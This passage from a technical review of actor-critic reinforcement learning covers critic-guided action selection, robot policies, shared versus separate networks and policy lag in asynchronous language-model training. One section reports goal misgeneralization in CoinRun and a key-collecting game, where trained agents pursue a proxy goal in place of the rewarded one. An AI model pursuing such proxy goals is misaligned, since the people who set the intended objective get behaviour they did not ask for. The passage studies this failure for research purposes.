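where the gradient is with respect to the action and β sets the size of the step. The formula resembles the training step for a deterministic actor, but it changes only the current action and leaves both networks alone.

This correction, called on-the-fly policy extraction (OPEX), takes one extra line of code. Across eight tasks with eight runs each, it beat both the ordinary IQL actor and SfBC on many tasks, often by a wide margin. A related method, test-time training, keeps updating the actor on the states it visits while Q stays frozen, and gave similar gains.

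OPEX raised returns with no new learning, so on those tasks the frozen critic must have contained useful information that the actor's choices didn't reflect. The gains don't prove that unfamiliar states were responsible, because the same correction would also help an actor that had learned imperfectly on familiar ones.

### Actors stuck on a lower peak

Jain and colleagues tried to reduce the shortfall of deterministic actors stuck at a lower peak of the critic's estimates. Suppose Q has peaks of 1 at a = −2, 2 at a = 0 and 3 at a = 3. An actor that climbs to a = 0 has a shortfall of 1, which neither more training nor OPEX reduces because the slope there is zero.

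Their algorithm, SAVO, trains several actors in sequence. The first follows Q as usual and reaches some action a₀. The next follows a modified function

Ψ(s,a) = max{Q(s,a), Q(s,a₀)}

which raises every lower value to the level the first actor has already reached. In the example, the peaks at −2 and 0 disappear into a flat region at height 2, and only the peak at 3 remains. An actor in the flat region would have no slope to follow, so SAVO trains a neural network to give a smooth approximation of Ψ and lets the actor climb that instead.

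The agent then executes whichever actor's action has the highest Q. That action can't have a lower Q than the first actor's, so the extra actors never increase the shortfall. If Q is accurate, they can't reduce the true return either, but an inaccurate Q could lead the agent to choose an action with a lower true return than the first actor's.

Jain and colleagues tested SAVO on seven tasks with ten runs each. In some tasks, a simulated robot could move only if its action fell within certain regions. In others, the agent chose among mining tools or recommended one of 10,000 items. SAVO outperformed TD3 with a single actor, agents that sampled extra actions near the actor's output, and agents that trained an ordinary group of actors. In one comparison, adding actors raised the return from 1,108 to 2,927 and then to 3,517, and about doubled the computing time.

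Those comparisons change the critic along with the actors, because an agent that chooses better actions also collects different data. Jain and colleagues came closer to the frozen-critic design in a further test. They trained an agent with three actors until it performed optimally, then removed the two extra actors and kept the critic. Performance dropped by a large margin. The remaining actor couldn't find the good actions, although their Q-values were still high.

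Restarting the actor's training doesn't seem to solve the problem. In the mining task, periodically resetting all or part of TD3's networks gave no improvement at any of the three intervals tested. SAVO made almost no difference in ordinary walking tasks, where Q tends to have a single peak that one actor can find. Jain and colleagues deliberately made Q hard to climb in several of their other tasks, so their results don't show how common it is for actors to get stuck on local peaks.

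### Saturated actors in DDPG

In the stuck DDPG runs described earlier, where Matheron and colleagues rewarded any step to the left, the actor had saturated. It output the largest allowed step to the right, 0.1, in every state, although the critic assigned higher values to leftward steps.

The actor drifts to an extreme before it has learned anything about the reward. When Matheron and colleagues removed all rewards from the task, training still pushed the actor to 0.1 or −0.1 very quickly. Whether a run then succeeds depends largely on how soon the agent finds the reward. In the original task, every run that found it within the first 50 steps succeeded, compared with 87 per cent of those that hadn't found it after 1,600 steps.

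About half of all actors drift to the right, but only about 1 per cent of runs fail. Neural networks usually smooth the sharp edge between rewarded and unrewarded actions into a slope that the actor can climb back up. In some failed runs, the network produced a dip between the two regions, and the local slope kept the actor at 0.1.

The researchers then replaced the actor's gradient step. Their modified agent sampled 100 actions and trained the actor towards the one with the highest Q. Its success rate soon reached 100 per cent. The modified agent also did better than DDPG on two larger robot tasks with rare rewards, though several other failures could contribute to the difference there. These agents used the new rule from the start, so the result shows how to prevent the deadlock but doesn't directly show that the rule can free an actor that is already stuck.

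### Does following the critic raise the true return?

A shortfall alone doesn't show whether the actor or the critic is at fault. An experimenter can find out by freezing both networks and running the agent twice, once with the actor's own actions and once with actions that the critic rates higher. If the true return is higher in the second run, the critic's ratings were useful and the actor hadn't learned to follow them. If it is lower, the critic's ranking was wrong, and the agent did better by not following it.

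The comparison has to use rewards from complete episodes, because the critic's estimate of the chosen action goes up by construction and a changed action also leads to different later states. Testing changes of several sizes is useful, since a small move towards actions the critic rates higher may help while a larger one hurts, as in the DDPG+BC example.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026) ran what amounts to such a test in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an actor purely by imitation, froze it, and used a separately trained critic to choose among N of the actor's proposals. The table shows success rates on Cube-Double, a simulated task in which a robot arm moves two cubes. The second critic, called transitive, estimates the value of reaching a distant goal by combining estimates for shorter stretches.

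| Candidates (N) | Success with IQL critic | Success with transitive critic |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| 2 | 69.3% | 19.5% |
| 4 | 77.1% | 26.1% |
| 8 | 69.3% | 18.7% |
| 16 | 68.8% | 11.7% |
| 32 | 62.4% | 11.2% |

Choosing one of 32 proposals at random gave a success rate of only 6.7 per cent, so the improvement comes from the critic's ranking and not from drawing more samples. The actor could already propose good actions, and the critic could pick them out.

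As the number of proposals, N, grows beyond four, the robot succeeds less often, even though the critic rates the selected proposal more highly. On average, the highest-rated of four proposals ranks at the 80th percentile of everything the actor might propose, by the critic's estimate, and the highest-rated of 32 ranks at the 97th.

Lin and colleagues think the reason is that a larger sample is more likely to include an unusual action that the critic wrongly rates highly. Suppose, for example, that an actor proposes a good action 50 per cent of the time, an ordinary one 48 per cent of the time and a harmful one 2 per cent of the time, and that the critic ranks the harmful one highest and the good one next. The agent then takes the good action 50 per cent of the time with one candidate, 87 per cent with four and only 52 per cent with 32, because the chance that the candidates include the harmful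 action has grown from 2 per cent with one to 48 per cent with 32. The Cube-Double results fit this explanation, though they don't identify which choices caused the failures.

The same paper tested an actor trained with guidance from its critic. On a puzzle task, it succeeded 32.0 per cent of the time. When the critic chose between two of the actor's proposals, the success rate rose to 63.6 per cent, and with four proposals it rose to 71.6 per cent. Training had evidently left much of the critic's information unused.

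Across 30 tasks, the average success rate was 68.49 per cent when an imitation actor was combined with an IQL critic, and 47.89 per cent when the two were trained in the usual way. Lin and colleagues conclude that offline agents should train the actor without the critic. Their evidence is stronger for choosing among proposals than for removing the critic from actor training. On the puzzle task, the best result for the imitation actor was 78.2 per cent, against 71.6 for the critic-trained actor with the same kind of selection, and the results for both varied widely between runs. Park and colleagues found that selection by SfBC beat DDPG+BC in only one of their 16 settings. The two studies use different tasks and actor networks, so they don't settle which method is better in general.

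### Robots that choose among sampled actions

Critic-guided selection is attractive in robotics because the policies are large and expensive to retrain. Many are vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce a short sequence of movements, called a chunk. In the usual arrangement, described in *DiVeR* (2026), the pretrained model proposes N chunks, a learned verifier scores them, and the robot executes the highest-scoring one. A verifier doesn't have to estimate expected return, so it isn't always a critic in the strict sense.

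Selecting among proposals helps only if they differ. The robot model in the *RLDX-1 Technical Report* (2026) samples action chunks at a raised temperature of 1.5 to 2.0 to make them more varied, then executes the one with the highest Q-value. But *Learning Low-Latency Action Verification for Frozen Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) points out that extra samples help only when the system can tell which one is most likely to advance the task.

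Korniak, Bagatella and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement*, compared selecting among a robot model's proposed actions with retraining the model. They started from π0.5, an existing model that succeeded on about 30 per cent of their simulated picking tasks, and improved it in three ways. The first kept the model frozen and used a critic to choose among 32 proposals. The second, called OGPO, trained the model towards actions the critic rated highly. The third retrained the model on its own successful attempts, without a critic.

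Both methods with a critic did better than retraining on successes. When the robot trained on a single task, critic-guided selection beat retraining by 26 percentage points and OGPO beat it by 53. With many training tasks, selection led by 15 to 21 points and OGPO by 43 to 50. On objects missing from training, the gains over the original model were up to 39 points. OGPO's advantage over selection suggests that the frozen model's proposals often didn't include the best action available.

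Wine bottles were an exception. The robot never trained on them, but the largest training set, with 144 tasks, added similar objects such as soap dispensers. The table shows how success on two unseen objects changed with that addition.

| Unseen object | Frozen model, critic chooses | Model trained on the critic (OGPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Atomiser | 29% → 42% | 42% → 58% |
| Wine bottle | 24% → 44% | 9% → 12% |

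The retrained model did better on atomisers. On wine bottles, both it and the model retrained only on successes did far worse than the original π0.5. Korniak and colleagues conclude that updating a policy can make it perform worse on objects unlike those in training, while a critic may still rank the frozen model's proposals usefully.

The experiment doesn't fully isolate the actor, because each method trained its own critic on its own experience and on a different schedule. OGPO's critic may have misjudged wine bottles, in which case its actor would have learned from bad estimates. If the critic from the frozen-model runs could restore OGPO's performance by choosing among the retrained model's proposals, that model could still produce the right movements. If it couldn't, retraining had probably removed them.

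## A test of actor and critic outside their training conditions

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent and then changed its environment, with no further learning. The critic's values no longer matched the actor's behaviour in the new environment, and they concluded that actor and critic had learned different goals. The experiments with a frozen critic, by contrast, kept the task the same and changed how the agent chose its actions.

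### A coin that never moves

The agent played CoinRun, one of 16 video games in the Procgen suite, which generates new levels at random. The agent starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Reaching the coin earns a reward of 10, the only reward in the game, and ends the episode. In training, the coin always lay at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with PPO for 200 million steps on 100,000 of these levels, then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place. The agent generally ignored the coin and ran to the right-hand end of the level.

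This is an example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in new conditions but uses them to pursue a goal other than the rewarded one, called a proxy goal. If the agent had run into the first enemy, that would have been a failure of capability instead. In another of the study's examples, an agent was rewarded for opening chests and trained where chests outnumbered keys. When keys outnumbered chests, it went out of its way to collect keys it didn't need.

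When Langosco and colleagues separated the two goals by placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the CoinRun training levels, the agent became much more likely to go for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound on the training signal from such levels. If returns run from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training levels separates the true goal from the proxy, a policy that pursues the proxy everywhere falls at most α short of the best return. With random coins in 2 per cent of levels, ignoring the coin lowers the return by at most 0.02. With no such levels, it doesn't lower the return at all, so both policies earn the same training reward. The bound shows when goal misgeneralization is possible, but not how likely it is.

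The same ambiguity affects the critic. On the original training levels, a critic that predicts reward from the distance to the wall can be just as accurate as one that uses the distance to the coin, so the training data doesn't force the actor and critic to use the same feature.

### The critic's values at the end of a level

To find out what the critic had learned, Langosco and colleagues compared its values for 950 images from different stages of CoinRun levels, with and without a visible coin. The values were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. When an agent has run past the coin to the wall, the critic therefore wrongly predicts a high return, even though the agent will probably earn nothing more.

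In training, a high value at the end of the level was correct because the agent was about to reach the coin. Discounting explains little of the rise in value as the agent approaches the end. With the study's γ of 0.999, a coin the agent will reach on its 35th step is worth 10 × 0.999³⁴ ≈ 9.67, compared with 10 for a coin it will reach on the next step. The rest of the rise probably reflects the enemies and obstacles the agent has already survived.

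The coin had some influence on the actor. Even when the coin was at the end of every training level, the agent missed a moved coin less often than a policy that couldn't see it would have.

### Walking through the wall

Langosco and colleagues then made the end wall permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's value peaked around the 35th step, when the agent was just to the left of the wall. The agent kept moving right and passed through, as it did in all 114 cases in which it reached the wall.

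Langosco and colleagues argue that an actor consistent with its critic would have stayed at the wall or returned to it after passing through. In their interpretation, the actor had learned to move right, the critic had learned to value reaching the wall, and neither had learned the intended goal of reaching the coin. They attribute the difference to inductive biases, a learning system's tendencies to favour some patterns over others that fit the training data equally well.

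The agent never stopped in any of the 114 cases. If those cases were independent, its true rate of stopping is probably below 3 per cent. But the conclusion about goals assumes that the actor should seek out states with high values, and PPO doesn't train it to do that.

PPO's critic estimates the state-value function V, so it can't compare stopping with walking on without a prediction of the state each leads to. The experimenters could supply that prediction because they knew what was behind the wall. Suppose the critic assigns a value of 9 to the state just before the coin's usual place and 6 to the state beyond the wall. With γ = 0.999, the TD errors are as follows.

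| Step | Reward | Value of next state | TD error |
|---|---|---|---|
| In training, move right and touch the coin | 10 | 0, because the episode ends | +1.0 |
| In training or in the test, stand still | 0 | 9 | −0.009 |
| In the test, move right through the wall | 0 | 6 | −3.0 |

By these numbers, walking through the wall is about 3 worse than standing still, so in that sense the actor departs from the critic. But the trained actor chooses actions from images alone, without using the critic's values. During training, moving right from this position had earned the coin and standing still had earned nothing, so a critic that estimated Q from the same experience would probably also have rated moving right highest and agreed with the actor there.

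Neither the actor nor the critic had any training data from beyond the wall, because during training the wall was solid and the episode ended at the coin. The critic's lower values there and the actor's continued movement are therefore both extrapolations. The actor may have kept moving right simply because that had worked in most of the states it had seen.

Some other agents use a learned evaluation to select actions. In *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) give the example of PlaNet, which predicts the results of many action sequences and scores them with a learned reward model. If PlaNet repeatedly chose sequences that this model scored poorly, its planning would have failed. The PPO agent in CoinRun has no planning step, so it cannot fail in this way.

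It is also a stretch to say the critic has a goal. Langosco and colleagues' formal definition compares two explanations of a policy's behaviour: that it is pursuing some reward, or that it is following an unoptimised rule. They calculated this comparison for a small grid world, not for CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) uses a different test, which is whether a model's behaviour achieves some unintended goal when the model is also capable of the intended one. This definition doesn't require an internal goal or a desire. Both definitions concern behaviour, and a critic takes no actions, so its "proxy goal" can only mean the feature its predictions track.

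The experiment shows that a critic can be a poor guide to what its actor will do in new conditions. The critic's value was highest at the wall, but the agent did not stop there in any of the 114 cases. Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could misgeneralize even if its critic had learned the true value function. Correcting the critic's predictions after training would not by itself change the actor's behaviour.

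Later work has repeated only part of the study. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a newly trained agent that also pursued the wrong goal when tested on 50,000 levels with different coin positions, though its scores use a different baseline. Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the permeable-wall comparison with the critic, so that result rests on one study of one game. A stronger test would use a Q critic and train the agent in some levels where it could walk past the coin's usual place. The critic would then rank the actions directly, in states that both the actor and the critic had learned about.

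### Why one reward can teach two different things

Choosing an action and predicting the reward that follows can depend on different features of the same image.

Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate this with two levels of Ninja, another Procgen game. The opening views are equivalent apart from their backgrounds, and the correct action in both is to move right. A PPO agent finishes one level in 24 steps and the other in 50, earning a reward of 10 at the end of each. At γ = 0.999, the opening states are therefore worth about 9.77 and 9.52. Only the background colour, which is irrelevant to the choice of action, reveals this difference. The critic can therefore reduce its error by learning that black backgrounds are worth more than blue ones, but that association is useless in new levels.

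The advantages hardly differ between the two levels. A wasted step at the start lowers the return by about 0.01 in either level, because the agent gets the same reward one step later. Training on accurate advantages therefore does little to make the actor's policy depend on the background.

*Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe and colleagues, 2025) describes a case where the actor and critic need entirely different information. An agent inspects parts on an assembly line and accepts or rejects each one. It earns more for correct decisions than for mistakes, and accepting a defective part ends the episode.

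Suppose a correct decision earns a reward of 1, there is no discounting, and the actor never makes a mistake. With seven parts left, including the current one, the state's value is 7. The critic needs only the number of parts left, and the actor needs only the condition of the current part, defective or not. If the actor received only the number of parts left, its best policy would be to reject every part, since that keeps the episode going. A critic given only the current part's condition couldn't distinguish a state with a value of 7 from one with a value of 2.

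### When the actor and critic share a network

Many agents that learn from images use one network to extract features, with separate output layers for the actor and critic. The shared network could in principle carry the information both need. But a combined loss adds their gradients, so training one can change features that the other uses. Suppose the actor's gradient would raise a shared weight by 0.3 and the critic's would lower it by 0.8. If the critic's loss counts half as much as the actor's, as in Garcin and colleagues' PPO settings, the net change is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1, and the weight moves in the wrong direction for the actor.

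In *Phasic Policy Gradient*, Cobbe, Hilton and colleagues (2020) tried to keep the benefits of sharing without this interference. Their algorithm, PPG, trains separate actor and critic networks with PPO's objectives. After every 32 rounds, an auxiliary phase also trains the actor's network to predict values, while penalising changes to its action probabilities. This gives the actor's network features useful for predicting values and keeps its behaviour nearly the same.

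PPG needed significantly less experience than PPO to learn nearly every Procgen game. Cobbe and colleagues also found that the actor and critic benefit from different amounts of training on the same data. PPO did best with three passes over each batch. In PPG, one pass was almost always best or nearly best for the actor, while training the critic more in the auxiliary phase helped up to about six passes. PPO's second and third passes therefore seem to help mainly by improving the critic.

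Cobbe and colleagues also built a version of PPG with one shared network and let the critic's gradient reach the shared layers only during the auxiliary phase. It performed almost as well as the version with two networks, which suggests that the timing of the critic's influence matters more than whether the actor and critic have separate weights.

In the same study, PPO with fully separate actor and critic networks did much worse on Procgen than PPO with a shared network. Raileanu and Fergus explain that the actor's gradients are sparse and noisy, especially when it learns from images, while the critic's loss gives a steadier signal for learning useful features. *DNA* (2022) likewise treats value learning as the less noisy task. It uses separate networks but transfers knowledge from the critic's network to the actor's.

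Raileanu and Fergus's algorithm, DAAC, replaces the critic's signal by also training the actor's network to predict advantages. Only a separate critic network learns to predict values. A second version, IDAAC, trains the actor's features not to indicate which of two observations came first in an episode, because the order would help to identify how much of the level remains. They trained agents on 200 levels of each game for 25 million steps, with ten runs per method. The table sets PPO's score on each type of level to 100.

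| Method | Training levels | New levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG did best on the training levels, but DAAC and IDAAC did better on new ones. Raileanu and Fergus checked the explanation by testing two altered versions of DAAC on four games. In one, the actor's separate network predicted values instead of advantages. In the other, the actor's network predicted advantages but shared its weights with the critic. Both versions did worse than DAAC on new levels. These comparisons support the explanation more directly than the main table does, because each version changes a single part of the method.

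They also trained PPO agents on between 200 and 10,000 levels and found that the agents with larger value errors did better on new levels. This correlation is weaker evidence against sharing, because a larger set of levels is harder to memorise and also gives the actor better practice.

PPG's actor network learns to predict values, yet PPG generalises much better than PPO, which seems to contradict this account. Garcin and colleagues found that the effect of extra value training depends on the size of the auxiliary batches. Training on small batches mainly added information about which level the agent was in. Performance improved only with large, varied batches, from which a network is more likely to learn features that predict value across many levels.

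### What separate networks learn to encode

Garcin and colleagues measured what information the actor's and critic's features contain at the end of training. They used mutual information, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. The table shows how this information changed in Procgen when PPO's actor and critic had separate feature networks instead of a shared one.

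| Information in the features | Actor | Critic |
|---|---|---|
| Which training level the agent is in | −20% | +35% |
| The value of the state | +37% | +41% |
| Which action led from one observation to the next | +23% | −48% |
| Whether two observations are consecutive | −96% | +324% |

The actor's features became more informative about actions and less informative about the particular level, while the critic's features changed in the opposite direction. Garcin and colleagues found similar specialisation with PPG and its variant DCPG.

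Separate networks also performed better, even against a shared network with four times as many parameters, so the gain is unlikely to have come simply from greater capacity. But the PPO comparison also changed the amount of training. The shared network was trained for three passes over each batch, while the separate actor was trained for one and the separate critic for nine. Cobbe and colleagues' results suggest that this schedule works better for both parts, so it may account for some of the improvement. Nine passes may also have helped the critic to memorise its training levels. The schedule could also help to explain why separate networks failed in one study and succeeded in the other.

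The 37 per cent rise in value information in the actor's features is surprising because the critic no longer trains those features directly, though it can still influence the actor through the advantages. Garcin and colleagues considered whether the actor had become better at extracting value information or had started to visit states whose images contain more of it.

The measurements favour the second explanation. The shared network extracted 89.3 per cent of the value information available in the images, and the separate actor network extracted 90.1 per cent, which is not a significant difference. But the images collected by the agent with separate networks contained more value information. An extra objective applied only to the critic could also change the data and lower the agent's returns. The critic therefore still influences the actor when their networks are separate, because it affects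 which experience both learn from.

The specialisation resembles the CoinRun result, in which the critic's values tracked a place and the actor's behaviour followed a direction. But the specialisation can't fully explain that result, because Langosco and colleagues' actor and critic shared a convolutional network and separated only in the layers above it. The two still responded differently to the permeable wall despite using the same features. Repeating the experiment with separate networks would show whether sharing those features had limited the disagreement.

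## Policy lag in distributed training runs

The CoinRun agent learned from its own recent play, but in large distributed systems the policy lag (the age of the data, measured in updates) can be much longer. Each machine collects data with its own copy of the actor, and the actor being trained has usually changed by the time the data arrives.

Policy lag is a gap between two versions of the actor, so it also occurs in systems that have no critic. If there is a critic, it learns from the older version's results, so its value estimates can be wrong for the newer version.

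### Why large systems use old copies of the actor

A3C (2016) ran many workers in parallel. Each worker computed gradients on its own copy of the network and sent them to a central server, where other workers might already have changed the parameters. Batched A2C ran all its environments on one current policy, but every step took as long as the slowest environment.

*IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018) removed this wait by separating acting from learning. Each worker copies the latest policy, runs it for a fixed number of steps and sends a central learner the states, actions and rewards, along with the probability the policy gave each action. The learner may update the policy several times before this data arrives. The fastest version processed 250,000 frames a second, over 30 times as many as single-machine A3C.

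The same problem is more severe for language models. Each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Answers vary greatly in length, so a synchronous system leaves processors idle until the longest answer in the batch is finished. An asynchronous system keeps generating new answers while it trains on earlier ones. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026) compared the two on six GPUs in *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* Updates averaged 97 seconds with synchronous training and 26 seconds with asynchronous training.

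### Lag in training without a critic

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a common way to train language models without a critic. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a checker gives each one a reward r, typically 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't. The advantage of an answer is

Â = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

If two answers out of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. The group's mean serves as the baseline, so there is no learned value estimate for the actor to disagree with. But the data is still off-policy if an old copy of the model wrote the answers.

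Li and colleagues measured the effect of policy lag using group-relative advantages and no critic. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems, using only answers whose lag was within a set limit. Higher limits slowed early learning, most clearly at eight updates.

They also divided the lag into generation lag, which builds up while the model is writing an answer, and waiting lag, which builds up while the finished answer waits for training. Suppose version 10 of the model writes the first half of an answer and version 12 writes the rest. If the trainer is at version 12 when the answer is finished and at version 17 when it uses the answer, the average generation lag is 1 update and the waiting lag is 5. Waiting lag grew when workers produced answers faster than the trainer could use them.

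The PACE method discards surplus answers, starting with those that have the most lag. It gives less weight to generation lag when the updated model still assigns similar probabilities to the text already written. Without this adjustment, the system might mostly discard long answers to hard problems. The table shows average accuracy on six maths benchmarks.

| Task | Synchronous | Asynchronous | Asynchronous with PACE |
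|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning (8B model) | 41.07% | 36.34% | 41.29% |
| Reasoning with code execution (4B model) | 45.06% | 29.24% | 47.91% |

Each figure comes from the checkpoint with the best average on these same benchmarks in the first 300 training steps, so all the figures are somewhat inflated. Still, asynchronous training lowered scores by about 5 points on one task and 16 on the other, and a faulty critic can't explain either drop.

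Lag can also make training collapse. In *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO*, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained two small Llama models with ordinary GRPO, giving the workers a new copy of the model every S updates. They varied S and the learning rate, and defined collapse as an abrupt, severe drop in reward. Both models gave the same results, shown here as the number of updates before collapse.

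| Updates between copies (S) | Learning rate 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 32 | 64 | Stable | Stable |
| 16 | 32 | 64 | 160 | Stable |
| 32 | 32 | 64 | 160 | 320 |

Runs were stable when S multiplied by the learning rate was 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ or less and collapsed when it was 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ or more. This product roughly indicates how far the model can move away from the workers' copy before they receive a new one.

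Among the runs that collapsed, the time to collapse depended only on the learning rate. Halving the rate from 10⁻⁶ doubled that time but didn't prevent collapse at any value of S. A long period of improvement is therefore weak evidence that a run is stable. However, four runs with S = 32 and learning rates between 5 × 10⁻⁸ and 8 × 10⁻⁸ remained stable for about 1,400 updates.

The times are approximate because Song and colleagues could date a collapse only to one of the moments when the workers received a new copy. They ran most settings once, although three runs of the larger Llama model at S = 32 gave identical times. An 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, tested only at S = 16, lasted twice as long at each learning rate that led to collapse.

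### How the lag reaches the critic

A state-value critic that perfectly fits data from an old policy μ learns the value of μ, while the actor in training is already a newer policy π. *BRACE* (Zhao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) proves this for the usual PPO critic and measures the gap in language-model training. In a maths run with uncorrected PPO, the average rewards of the two policies differed by 0.06 to 0.08 after about 170 updates. The gap was largest near the start of an answer, where the two policies still have the most text left to write differently.

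Suppose the old version of the policy solves a problem 40 per cent of the time and the new one 60 per cent. The critic's estimate for the prompt is 0.4, so the new version's answers score 0.2 above it on average, whereas the average difference from a correct baseline would be zero. As in the earlier example with λ = 1, the critic's error cancels out of the average gradient if the tokens come from the current policy or the update reweights them exactly, but the cancellation is only approximate once the algorithm clips those weights.

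Returns from an older version of a model can mislead the actor even with a perfect baseline. Suppose the model can begin a proof with method A or method B. The old version completes the proof correctly 60 per cent of the time with A and 40 per cent with B. The new version has the same success rate with A but has improved to 80 per cent with B, so it should choose B. The old data still favours A. Reweighting the first choice corrects how often each method appears in the data, but the success rates in that data remain 60 per cent for A and 40 per cent for B.

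*COPC* (Hu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem advantage staleness and separates it from errors in the weights on the actor's own updates, because correcting those weights doesn't correct the returns that follow. GRPO's advantages can be stale in the same way, since they also depend on how the old version of the policy finished its answers.

### Importance ratios and V-trace

Importance ratios (an action's probability under the new policy divided by its probability under the old one) can reweight old data to match the new policy's choices. The ratios multiply over a sequence of actions, so a few samples can dominate the result.

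IMPALA's correction, V-trace, caps the ratios. Its target for the critic is

v(sₜ) = V(sₜ) + ρₜδₜ + γcₜρₜ₊₁δₜ₊₁ + γ²cₜcₜ₊₁ρₜ₊₂δₜ₊₂ + …

where δ is the TD error, and ρ and c are the importance ratio capped at ρ̄ and c̄ respectively. The sum covers a fixed number of steps. Without lag, and with both caps at 1 or above, every weight is 1 and the target is the ordinary multi-step return.

Espeholt and colleagues show that c̄ affects only how fast the critic learns, while ρ̄ determines which policy it ends up evaluating. If the critic stores its values in a table, that policy gives each action a probability proportional to

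min(ρ̄μ(a|s), π(a|s))

Suppose that in the earlier two-action state, where left is worth 1 and right is worth 3, the old policy chooses left and right with probabilities (0.9, 0.1) and the new policy with (0.1, 0.9). With ρ̄ = 1, the smaller of the old and new probabilities is 0.1 for each action, so the critic evaluates (0.5, 0.5), which is neither the old policy nor the new one.

| Cap (ρ̄) | Policy the critic evaluates | State value |
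|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.9, 0.1), the old policy | 1.2 |
| 1 | (0.5, 0.5) | 2.0 |
| 3 | (0.25, 0.75) | 2.5 |
| 9 or more | (0.1, 0.9), the new policy | 2.8 |

With the cap ρ̄ at 1, the critic's value is 0.8 too high for the old policy and 0.8 too low for the new one. Raising the cap to 9 removes the error, but each sample of the action right then counts nine times, and these samples make up only a tenth of the data. A designer who keeps the cap low accepts some critic error in exchange for less noise. This error is not actor shortfall, because the critic estimates only V.

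### Corrections for language-model critics

V-trace suits tasks with frequent rewards, but a language model usually gets its only reward at the end of an answer. Zhao and colleagues point out that a V-trace sum that stops before the end contains no reward, only the critic's estimates. A sum that reaches the end includes the reward, but multiplies it by a capped ratio for every token along the way. If each ratio is 0.99, the reward's weight after 1,000 tokens is about 0.00004.

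BRACE multiplies at most 100 ratios and then passes the final reward back without shrinking it further. In the example, the reward keeps a weight of about 0.37, however long the answer is. Beyond those 100 tokens, the critic still learns from the old policy's text. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of research questions that require repeated searches, BRACE scored 0.269, while the best of five methods without a critic correction scored 0.245. The critic's measured improvement was modest. On another search task, the gap between the critic's average prediction and the current policy's average reward was about 0.07 late in training, compared with 0.08 to 0.10 for the other methods.

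Hu and colleagues' method, COPC, weights each TD error by the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old policy's for that token alone, limited to between 0.80 and 1.28. Because it doesn't multiply ratios across tokens, the weight on the final reward doesn't depend on the answer's length. If the old policy gives two tokens probabilities of (0.5, 0.5) and the new one gives (0.6, 0.4), the ratios are 1.2 and 0.8, and the critic learns to evaluate the new policy exactly. V-trace with ρ̄ = 1 would evaluate (0.56, 0.44). But if the old policy is (0.9, 0.1) and the new one is (0.1, 0.9), COPC's critic evaluates about (0.85, 0.15), which is close to the old policy. The correction therefore works best when the two policies assign similar probabilities to each token.

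COPC also corrects the actor's weights by excluding any token whose ratio falls outside the same range from the actor's update. The table gives average accuracy with a maximum lag of 8 updates for maths and 14 for search.

| Method | Learned critic | Maths with code execution | Search |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Yes | 43.63% | 37.40% |
| V-trace | Yes | 45.35% | 37.80% |
| DAPO, a variant of GRPO | No | 46.35% | 41.29% |
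| COPC, correcting only the actor's weights | Yes | 48.11% | 40.80% |
| COPC | Yes | 50.29% | 44.57% |

The last two rows are the cleanest comparison because they differ only in whether COPC corrects the returns. The correction adds 2.2 points in maths and 3.8 in search. It changes both the critic's targets and the actor's advantages, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from a more accurate critic.

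The two corrections also interact. Loosening the limits on the return correction improved accuracy on AIME 2025, a maths competition, when COPC excluded tokens strictly, but reduced it when COPC excluded few tokens. COPC finished with similar accuracy on the same competition at lags of 8 and 64 updates. That test covered only COPC, so it doesn't show how the other methods would have performed at a lag of 64.

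### Learning from old answers without importance ratios

Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Gibbs-Gap Policy Optimization for Off-Policy RL with Verifiable Rewards*, use neither a critic nor ratios between the old and new policies. Their method, GGPO, adjusts the reward for each answer y:

R(y) = r(y) − β log(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Here π_ref is a saved copy of the model, called the reference, and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The policy that best balances reward and penalty makes R equal for all answers to a prompt.

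Suppose β = 1 and the reference assigns a probability of 0.5 each to a correct and a wrong answer. The best policy assigns them 0.73 and 0.27. R is then 1 − log(0.73/0.5) ≈ 0.62 for the correct answer and 0 − log(0.27/0.5) ≈ 0.62 for the wrong one. GGPO trains the model to reduce the differences in R within each group of answers. R should be equal across the answers whichever version of the model wrote them, so old answers remain useful, provided they cover enough of what the new model might write.

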